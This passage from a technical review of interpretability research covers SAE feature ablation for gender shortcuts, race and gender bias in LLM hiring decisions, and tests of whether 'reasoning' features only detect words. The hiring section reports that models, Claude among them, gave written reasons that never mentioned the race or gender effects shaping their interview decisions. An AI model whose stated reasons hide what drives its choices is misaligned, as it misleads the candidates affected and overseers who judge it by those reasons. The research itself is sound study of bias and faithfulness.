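Some logic scores rose slightly, again without anyone identifying a distracting concept, but the same edit damaged arithmetic. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit did the most damage on rare facts, whereas LASER had helped mainly with rare facts. The two methods delete different components, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to argue that the components a model can do without are just noise.

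## Gender and race features in judgements about people

LASER could raise accuracy without anyone knowing what the deleted components represented. In research on judgements about people, experimenters instead start by choosing a property that shouldn't affect the answer, usually gender or race, and then test whether a model uses it.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every training example right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that used only gender would be right about profession half the time.

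### How SHIFT works

The classifier is a linear layer that predicts a profession from the activations of a small language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B. The method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), first uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's performance on the training biographies. This step shortlisted 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

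The researchers then read the texts that activate each feature, looked at the words it promotes, and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They set the features they rejected to zero, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma. These included features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies with the features still at zero.

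None of these steps uses the balanced set, so the gains can't come from choosing the deletions that score best on it. Retraining alone can't explain them either, because the original classifier had the same training data. If gender were still easy to read from the activations, retraining would teach the classifier to use it again.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, with "nurse" counted as female, so the ideal is 50%. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

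| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
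| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

A rival method, the concept bottleneck, classifies a text using only how similar its representation is to each concept in a list. It beat SHIFT on Gemma until the team retrained SHIFT's linear layer. After retraining, SHIFT matched a classifier trained on balanced data in both models.

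The two accuracies also show how many correct answers the ablation turned into errors. For male professors and female nurses, the classifier is either right about both labels or wrong about both. For everyone else, it is right about exactly one. Its accuracy on male professors and female nurses is therefore the sum of the two percentages minus 50. For Gemma, removing the features lowered this accuracy from 99.6% to 77.5% and raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from about 36% to 75%. So the ablation removed the dependence on gender but also caused many new errors. Retraining corrected most of these errors, raising accuracy to 97.4% on the first group and 92.6% on the second.

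Random features are a weak control here, as elsewhere, and the comparison with neurons is more useful. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data, which SHIFT didn't have, to find the neurons most responsible for the gender predictions, but removing those neurons still worked worse than SHIFT. They attribute this to the neurons also helping to identify the profession. They gave up on choosing neurons by hand because almost none were interpretable. This is a reason for caution about any ablation that relies on neuron labels, including the one for Bible verses.

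*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test with a different way of selecting SAE features and obtained results comparable to SHIFT's or slightly better, so the basic result seems sound. But Marks and colleagues knew that gender was the shortcut because they had put it there. Although this makes success easy to measure, it only weakly tests their further claim that a person could use SHIFT to find a shortcut nobody suspected.

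### Would deleting the pronouns work as well?

A 2025 post on LessWrong, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that success on the biography test does not show that SAEs are useful, because the test is too easy. Ten of the 55 features removed from Pythia belong to the embedding, which turns each token into a vector before any layer adds context. These features can therefore represent only individual tokens, such as "she" or "his".

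| Change to the Pythia classifier | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Remove only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the 45 other features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, classify from layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

For the last row, the critics used no SAE. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained an ordinary classifier on the biased set. They did the same with only another model's embedding and reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

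The comparison slightly favors word deletion. Marks and colleagues' classifier uses layer 4, where deletion gave only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. If the critics picked layer 1 because it scored well on the balanced set, they used information that SHIFT doesn't use. Still, word deletion takes only a few lines of code and comes close enough to SHIFT that the test can't show much of an advantage for SAEs.

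One commenter accepted the main criticism but argued that the experiment still showed that SHIFT works as intended, since it could have left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the shortcut. The experiment did not show that SHIFT outperforms simpler methods, and the commenter worried that SHIFT might be equivalent to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. The commenter saw only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. SHIFT still has the advantage that, unlike deletion, it doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance.

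Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) provide part of that evidence in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They raised Pythia's accuracy from 59% to 90% by using a newer type of SAE on layer 4 alone. This shows that gender can be removed after the embedding, but the features they removed might still respond mainly to pronouns.

The critics suggested testing SHIFT on reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. *SteerRM* (2026) does something similar by suppressing SAE features for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, so that a response's format affects its score less. The paper argues that subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain responses is worse, because that difference also contains information about quality. But Markdown consists of visible symbols, so stripping them out before scoring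 is again an obvious baseline.

### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automated benchmark for SAEs called spurious correlation removal (SCR). Its score is the share of the possible improvement that an ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

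The benchmark ranks SAE features by attribution to a classifier:

attribution = (effect on the classifier's score per unit of activation) × (average activation on one class − average activation on the other)

Suppose each unit of a feature's activation adds 0.5 to the score for "female", and its activation averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's. Its attribution is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A feature that averages 3 on both has an attribution of zero, however much it affects the score.

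In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human reader in judging which of the highest-ranked features are irrelevant to profession. Its agreement with the researchers' own labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A faster version drops the judge and ranks features by their attribution to a classifier trained to predict gender. The two versions' scores correlate well (0.81), but the faster one requires knowing the shortcut in advance, so it tests whether an SAE separates gender from profession but not whether anyone could discover that gender was the problem.

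The benchmark also showed how much the shortcut depends on the classifier's training. Marks and colleagues' Gemma classifier relied mostly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues' Gemma classifier relied mostly on profession, and it hardly used gender at all when they trained it on larger batches of examples. They therefore reversed the test for Gemma, removing profession features to improve predictions of gender, which rose from 64% to 83% at best. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the general rule of removing features of whichever property the classifier initially predicts better. The test therefore corrects a shortcut in a small layer that the experimenters added, and success doesn't show that gender features distort the language model's own answers.

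### Scores since 2025

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes SCR. Most SCR scores published since are far below the 0.86 of the original Pythia experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports an average of 0.045 when the benchmark removes two features, 0.121 for ten and 0.241 for 500. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.007, so noise does not explain the low scores.

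In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) removed 20 gender features from Pythia-70M for each of four pairs of professions. Scores ranged from 0.003 to only 0.066, with the original pair, professors and nurses, scoring highest. They used a single layer and an older type of SAE, whereas SHIFT had removed 55 features from many parts of the model.

Gadgil and colleagues' results also suggest why removing a fixed number of features can fail. They combined eight SAEs in two ways. Scores were the best in the study when each SAE learned what the previous ones had failed to reproduce, and the worst when all eight learned independently. The researchers suggest that the independent SAEs contained many near-copies of the same gender features, so removing 20 features left other copies in place.

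An SAE that reproduces a model well doesn't necessarily do well on SCR. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions scored notably lower than others that preserved them about equally well. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested a constraint that improved reconstruction. The constraint raised SCR scores consistently for Pythia-160M, but for Gemma-2-2B it did so only when the SAE used more features per token.

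Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to stop SAEs from relying on words that often occur together. They replaced 30% of the tokens, chosen at random, with "..." while collecting activations to train the SAE. With 160 active features per token, this raised the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score from 0.08 to 0.20 for Pythia-160M and from 0.28 to 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B, but at other settings it sometimes lowered the score slightly.

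They also tested classifiers on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Masking improved the classifiers that used SAE features by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, but classifiers trained on raw activations were still better. This is a reason to skip the SAE if the only goal is a classifier that works well on new data. It is a weaker objection to SHIFT, which is meant to let a person see and reject what the classifier uses. A classifier trained on raw activations would also learn a gender shortcut if its training data contained one.

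### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied decisions that language models make themselves, rather than those made by added classifiers. They gave models real resumes for IT jobs and asked whether to interview the candidate. They varied the name on each resume to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with the same resumes.

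Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. Bias was close to zero in simple prompts, but it returned when the researchers added details such as a description of Meta's company culture. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Any bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing all the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

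When the three commercial models had to give reasons before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in Claude Sonnet 4's longer written reasoning about 63 resumes for which its decision changed when the candidate's identity did.

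In one example, Claude evaluated the same military and government experience under two names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, writing that her skills were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, citing his government background and outdated resume format, although it had noted similar concerns about Williams. Some of these decisions may have been so close that any change of name could reverse them. Comparing decisions for two names that suggest the same race and gender would show how many. But chance can't easily explain why the same groups consistently have an advantage, so the written reasons leave out something that affects the decisions.

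### Neutralizing race and gender directions

To remove this influence, Karvonen and Marks found a race direction and a gender direction in each layer of four open models. They subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other, using a separate set of artificial scenarios, and scaled the result by how much each entry normally varies. They then changed the residual stream at every token:

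*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h* − *b*) *d*

Here *d* is the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If white candidates average 3 and Black candidates average 5, the edit puts every activation at 4. Projecting the direction out would put them all at 0 instead. In early tests, this left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit always reduced bias to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the resume gave no name but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black or mostly white college. The directions came from scenarios with no connection to these colleges, which is good evidence that the directions represent race and not just particular names.

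Equal interview rates don't prove that the decisions are good, since a model that accepted everyone would also show no bias. Unlike the biography test, the hiring test has no right answers to check the decisions against. The table therefore gives the interview rates in the realistic prompts and the MMLU scores, before and after the edit.

| Model | Interview rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
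| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Gemma-2 is the clearest success, because its bias nearly vanished while little else changed. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's rate. The largest gap they report in their summary is 12 points. If two equally large groups end up at a rate between their old ones, closing a gap of that size moves the overall rate by at most 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap would add at most another 6. The edit therefore probably made the model more lenient in general.

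Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasons of commercial models, whose activations they couldn't edit, and edited the activations of open models, so the experiments don't directly connect the written reasons to the internal directions. In an exploratory analysis of models that explained their decisions, demographic SAE features stood out more when the researchers traced influence from about 70% of the way through the layers than when they traced it from the final output. This might mean that the models represent race or gender without writing about it, but the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they drew no firm conclusion.

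Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected to this approach, arguing that a model should know about demographic differences and deliberately avoid acting on them, because making it blind to them could distort its judgement elsewhere. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller tested whether Gemma-2-9B's stereotyping can be separated from its ability to recognize demographics. Removing SAE features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model still recognized demographics from names as accurately as before.

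## Features labelled as reasoning that respond to words

The label "reasoning" is much harder to check than the label "gender", which is fairly easy to check on biographies because a reader can tell whether the subject is a man or a woman. Step-by-step solutions differ from other text in vocabulary as well as logic, so a feature that responds only to the vocabulary can easily be mislabelled as a reasoning feature. A researcher who then suppresses that feature will mistake a result about certain words for a finding about reasoning.

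### How researchers find reasoning features

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by contrastive selection. They run a model on reasoning text and on other text, record how active each SAE feature is on both, and keep the features whose activity differs most.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined what this method finds in six open models. Their reasoning text came either from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or from answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection that consists mostly of web text. They cut every text into pieces of 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in each piece, and ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

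*d* = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation

If a feature averages 5 on reasoning text and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 4, then *d* is 0.5. The team kept the 100 features with the highest *d* as candidates.

A feature can have a high *d* for reasons other than reasoning. Solutions contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let" than web text does, and because the method uses the highest activation in each piece of text, a single "wait" can make a word detector look like a reasoning feature. The subject matter also differs, since most web text contains no mathematics. Features that track reasoning in general should be candidates for both mathematics solutions and general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models the two lists of 100 candidates had only 11 to 32 features in common.

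Ma and colleagues therefore set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- *Reasoning specificity*: it is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- *Non-spurious correlation*: it stays inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, such as "therefore".
- *Semantic invariance*: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

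Contrastive selection tests only the first.

### Inserting a few words into unrelated text

To test the second criterion, the team found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate was most active, then inserted a few into text from the Pile, typically three tokens in a 64-token text. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing random words. For each method, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and calculated *d* again. The largest of the eight values determined the candidate's class.

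The table covers the 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a source of reasoning text.

| Class | Effect of inserted words (*d*) | Candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | 10–55 |

In the main result, which combines the first three classes, a few words raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates. The range was 43% to 96% in the other eight configurations, which used older models or different ways of ranking features.

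Taking the best of eight methods probably didn't inflate these figures much. With 500 texts on each side, a *d* of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so chance would rarely produce it. But a *d* of 0.2 is still a small effect. If activations followed a bell curve, an altered text would have a higher activation than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a *d* of 0.8. The 23% to 66% of candidates with large effects are the clearest cases of word detectors. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of candidates had large effects.

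Inserting words into a text can clearly raise a feature's activation without raising it as far as real reasoning text does. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate features' average activation was 417 on unaltered text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted words seem to account for almost all of the difference between unaltered text and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests that a few very high activations dominate the averages and that the words account for only about a third of the difference in a typical case.

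### Counterexamples written by a language model

Candidate features that barely respond to inserted words might still respond to a sentence pattern. Ma and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a candidate's top tokens and some reasoning text that strongly activated it. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, then two kinds of text to test it.

Gemini wrote two kinds of text to look for counterexamples. The first is non-reasoning text that contains the proposed pattern, which counts as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeds half of its highest value on reasoning text. The second is a paraphrase of reasoning text that avoids the pattern, which counts if the activation stays below 5% of that highest value. For a feature whose highest activation on reasoning text is 40, the thresholds are 20 and 2. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round for up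 to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

One feature was active on text in which the writer plans how to calculate the number of stickers Jane has left. It was also active on a first-person description of stocking a break room with coffee and organizing cables, which used words such as "first" and "thoroughly". It was inactive on an impersonal version of the sticker problem that still subtracted 4 from 7. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature responds to a style of first-person narration.

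The team tested 248 of the 364 context-dependent candidates from the main configurations this way. Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also classified none of the 126 candidates tested from the other configurations as genuine.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One text labelled as non-reasoning describes how hikers must find a ridge on the map and then cross a glacier, but planning a route arguably involves reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the reasoning they should preserve. In one original text, the writer considers which recent developments in AI to discuss, while the paraphrase states that generative AI is advancing quickly. A feature that represents planning could therefore activate on the hiking text but not on the paraphrase about AI.

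The test may also be too strict for any feature to pass, because Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and made the final classification. Running the same test on features with simple, well-established meanings would show how often a correctly labelled feature passes.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours a recurring word

Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might tend to find word detectors. A common way to train an SAE is to minimize

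(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the feature activations)

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The team applies this to a simplified model of the activity on reasoning text:

*h* = *av* + *bg*

Here *v* is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The random term *bg* represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It spreads evenly over *n* other directions and has a total size of about *b*. The SAE has one feature for each direction, so without the penalty it could reproduce *h* perfectly.

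With the penalty, the best activation for each feature is the original value moved λ/2 towards zero, or zero if the value was smaller than λ/2. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.75, so the feature stays active. If the varied content is spread over 100 directions, its typical size along each is 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. Almost all of these values are below 0.25, so the SAE sets them to zero.

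The team proves that the share of the varied content's squared size that survives is at most

2φ(*u*) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*n* / (2*b*)

and φ(*u*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *u*. For 100 directions, *u* = 0.5 × 10/2 = 2.5 and φ(2.5) is about 0.0175, so the limit is 0.035/2.5 = 0.014, or 1.4%. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives the last column below.

| Directions (*n*) | Typical size along each | *u* | Upper limit | Exact share kept |
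|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no useful limit | 42% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The SAE preserves 0.75², or 56%, of the cue's squared size in every row. The cue and the varied content start at the same total size, but with 100 directions the SAE loses nearly all of the varied content.

This conclusion assumes that the pieces of reasoning have only the cue in common. If backtracking had its own fixed direction regardless of the words used to express it, the same formula would preserve that direction as well as it preserves "wait". The mathematics therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but not whether models represent reasoning in a way that an SAE would miss. Ma and colleagues present the mathematics only as motivation for their experiments.

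### Steering can still change reasoning

Ma and colleagues also amplified three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Only one had a small effect, though they describe the changes as minimal. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, well above the lowest result, so the steering may have prevented the model from giving usable answers. On AIME, one feature made no difference and the other two lowered accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0%.

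Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, found that the same kind of steering improved DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B. They chose ten words unusually common in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, then looked for SAE features most active around those words. They read the texts that activated the top 200 features and kept the 46 features that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Four of these were most active on text such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "But let me check".

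The team amplified each of the 46 features on Math500 and selected the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened the model's reasoning. They report detailed results for seven of these ten, and six of those seven raised accuracy on all three tests. The largest gain came from a feature labelled as uncertainty, which raised accuracy on AIME from 53.3% to 66.7%.

That gain is only four more right answers out of 30. The best result on GPQA was eight more out of 198, and the gains on Math500 are biased because the team chose the features using that test. The team also compared every feature with the same unsteered results, so if those results were low by chance, every feature would look better than it is. The evidence that these features improve reasoning is therefore only suggestive.

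A stronger argument that the features detect more than words comes from the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training in long reasoning. When Galichin and colleagues adapted an SAE to the base model's activity on reasoning text, only 4% of the 46 features had a close match. If the features only detected words like "wait", the base model should have had similar ones, since it read the same words. But training can change a feature's direction without changing what the feature responds to. Even an SAE adapted to the reasoning model itself recovered only 51% to 60% of the 46, so the matching also missed many features.

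In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) changed how often three DeepSeek models showed behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. They had GPT-4o label these behaviours in 500 solutions. To find a direction for each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream over the passages with that label and subtracted the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's direction made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

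Ma and colleagues list this study among those that use SAE features, but its directions are differences between averages, so their results don't directly apply to it. The same confound could still be present, because passages labelled as backtracking probably contain "wait" unusually often, and a model that writes "wait" more often may have its output labelled as backtracking more often. The study also measured how common the behaviours were but didn't measure whether the answers improved.

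The same team measured accuracy in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). They trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on activations averaged over whole sentences, which reduces the influence of single words. They used the features as categories of reasoning, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each category in a base model. The base model then wrote the solutions. Whenever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

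For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. For models trained on another model's written reasoning, steering closed only 11% of the gap. The 76% result is good evidence that the vectors can bring out useful reasoning in a base model. But the team trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token, so some may work partly by promoting words such as "wait".

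### What would reconcile the findings

Ma and colleagues mostly tested which texts activate a feature, while the steering studies mostly tested the effect of amplifying one. Both sets of results could be right if a feature responds to "wait" and also makes the model write "wait", after which the model checks its work. Ma and colleagues propose this explanation themselves. The improvement from steering would then be real, even though the feature would not represent checking.

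Longer reasoning can't be the only explanation, because the uncertainty feature that gave the largest gain on AIME made solutions slightly shorter on all three tests. Differences between models may matter too. Ma and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model and SAE as Galichin and colleagues, but chose their candidate features by a different method and steered only Gemma. The steering strength they used was one Galichin and colleagues had found suitable for the DeepSeek model, and it may have been too strong for Gemma.

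One experiment would amplify a feature in the DeepSeek model while preventing the model from writing the words associated with it. If accuracy still rose, the feature would be doing more than promoting those words. A second experiment would raise the logits of those words directly, without changing the feature. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain from amplifying the feature would not be evidence that it is a reasoning feature. Running the search for counterexamples on the 46 features would also show whether they meet the three criteria.

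A feature that fails the criteria can still be relevant to reasoning. Suppose a model nearly always writes "wait" when it has found a mistake, and a feature is active whenever the model writes that word. The feature would be a reliable sign of self-correction in the model's own solutions, but it would fail the second criterion if it responded to "wait" in a recipe, and the third if it didn't respond to a correction phrased differently. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that combine wording with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

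### Testing a label before an ablation

A label such as "reasoning" or "Bible verses" is a hypothesis, and researchers should test it on counterexamples before treating an ablation of the feature as evidence about that concept. Suppose that suppressing a "reflection" feature raises a model's accuracy. If the feature responds to "wait" in any context, accuracy may have risen only because the model stopped writing a word that leads it to abandon good solutions, so the result would not show that reflection itself is harmful.

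An experimenter could run the same test on the neurons that Monitor's descriptions link to Bible verses in the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11. One group of texts would contain clock times, contract section numbers and software versions but no scripture, and a second group would retell Bible stories without verse numbers. If the neurons were active only on the first group, the improvement after their removal would be evidence about the effect of numbers separated by punctuation. If they were active only on the second, the biblical label would be much more credible.

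The counterexamples should also produce activations similar to those on the decimal questions, because Monitor's descriptions are based mostly on the texts that activate each neuron most strongly.

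## Controls that show why removing a feature helped

Counterexamples can show what a feature responds to, but not why a model answers better without it. Ablating the feature has side effects, any of which could explain a higher score.

### Gains that leave the cause in place

Removing hundreds of active neurons reduces the activity that later layers receive, whatever the neurons represent. To check whether this reduction alone explains the improvement, an experimenter can keep the neurons and scale down the layer's whole output instead. For example, if the neurons supplied a tenth of the output, multiplying the whole output by 0.9 would remove about as much. If scaling improved reasoning about as much as removing the neurons did, the choice of neurons would have made no difference.

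An ablation may also shift the model towards one answer. Imagine a test with 100 yes-or-no questions, where the right answer is "no" for 70 of them.

| | Right on "no" questions | Right on "yes" questions | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 35 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 59% | 65% |
| After ablation | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 68% | 60% |

Removing the feature raises accuracy by nine points, but the model becomes worse at distinguishing questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". Accuracy rises because the model answers "no" more often, and "no" is usually correct. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question reveals this shift, as does testing on equal numbers of each.

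On tasks with long solutions, some of the gain may come from fewer solutions reaching the token limit, as may have happened with SWEET. Rerunning both versions with a limit that neither reaches controls for this. Any remaining gain could still come from the model stopping before it abandons a right answer. A comparison with budget forcing can test that explanation.

The scoring rule can create a gain too. If a scorer accepts only a number at the end of a response, it will reject "She needs 12 more tickets", so an ablation that makes the model terser will raise the score. Experimenters can accept any wording of the right answer, or compare the logits of the candidate answers directly. They can also add worked examples to the prompt to show the expected format. LASER's gains on word problems disappeared once the prompt contained four worked examples.

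### The best of 200 useless edits

Choosing the best of many ablations can produce an apparent gain even if none of them works. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and an experimenter tests 200 useless edits on the same ten questions. Each edit randomly changes which questions the model gets right, but the model still has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly.

| Score out of 10 | Chance for one edit | Expected number among 200 |
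|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 9 | 4.0% | 8.1 |
| 8 | 12.1% | 24.2 |
| 7 | 21.5% | 43.0 |
| 6 | 25.1% | 50.2 |
| 5 or fewer | 36.7% | 73.4 |

There is a 70% chance that at least one edit gets a perfect score, and the best edit scores 9.7 on average. On new questions, its accuracy falls back to 60%.

Real edits usually change few answers, which makes the bias smaller. If the model started with six of ten answers right and each edit changed about one answer, correcting as many as it spoiled on average, the best of 200 edits would still average 8.6 right. Adding questions reduces the bias only gradually. With 1,000 questions, if each edit fully reshuffled which answers were right, the best edit would average about 64%.

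A search over many settings can find one that scores well by luck, so the chosen setting should be tested on questions that weren't used to choose it. Ali and colleagues tried 256 combinations of layer and percentage on ten questions and then tested the best one on the full test set, so luck in the search can't explain their gains.

Testing on new questions of the same kind doesn't reveal a shift in answer bias or format, because the shift helps on those questions too. To detect one, the experimenter also needs to check that removing the feature helps more than the best unlabelled deletion found in an equally long search. LASER's success showed why this comparison is needed.

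### Matched controls

Many of the earlier experiments compared the chosen neurons with random ones, most of which would have been nearly inactive on the questions. A matched control removes the same number of other features with similar activity.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used such controls on Google's Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. In one of their tasks, each prompt sets up arbitrary rules, such as answering "find" when a list of words contains both "produce" and "smell". They found nine SAE features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts, including prompts with different rules.

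Setting the nine features to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. The team added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so the loss didn't come from replacing the model's activity with an imperfect copy. They then removed 20 other sets of nine features, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly as the original nine. Accuracy with these sets removed averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Removing nine active features therefore lowers accuracy slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the drop to 18.4%.

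Twenty control sets also show how much the result varies with the choice of features. If the nine target features were no different from the control features, they would give the lowest of the 21 scores only about 5% of the time.

The starting accuracy was 100% because the team used only examples that the model had answered correctly. Removing features could not raise the score, so the experiment could show that features were useful but not that they were harmful. A search for harmful features has to include questions the model gets wrong.

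The difference between removing target features and removing control features also varied widely. With another type of SAE, on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the five target features and 98.3% after removing matched controls.

An experimenter could pair each of the 500 Bible-verse neurons with another neuron in the same layer that fires about as often and as strongly on the same comparisons. The paired neurons' output vectors should also match in length, because at the same activation, a neuron whose output vector is twice as long adds twice as much to the residual stream.

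An earlier experiment illustrates the danger of matching only the number of neurons in a control. In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) used GPT-4 to find 113 neurons in Llama 2 7B that promote words such as "add" and "therefore". Adding random noise to these neurons' output vectors cut accuracy on GSM8K from 16.8% to 4.5%. Doing the same to 113 randomly chosen neurons cut accuracy to 11.4%.

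The model multiplies a neuron's output vector by its activation, so it also multiplies any noise added to that vector. With the standard prompt, the chosen neurons had an average activation of 2.51, compared with 1.15 for random neurons. The chosen neurons therefore probably put about twice as much noise into the residual stream, which could explain part of the difference in effect regardless of what they represent.

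The method failed on Llama 3 8B. Adding noise to only 10 to 20 random neurons as a control reduced accuracy from 45.2% to less than 2%, so the comparison couldn't show anything about the target. Rai and Yao suspect that the noise pushed the model's activity outside its normal range.

### Reversing a ranking

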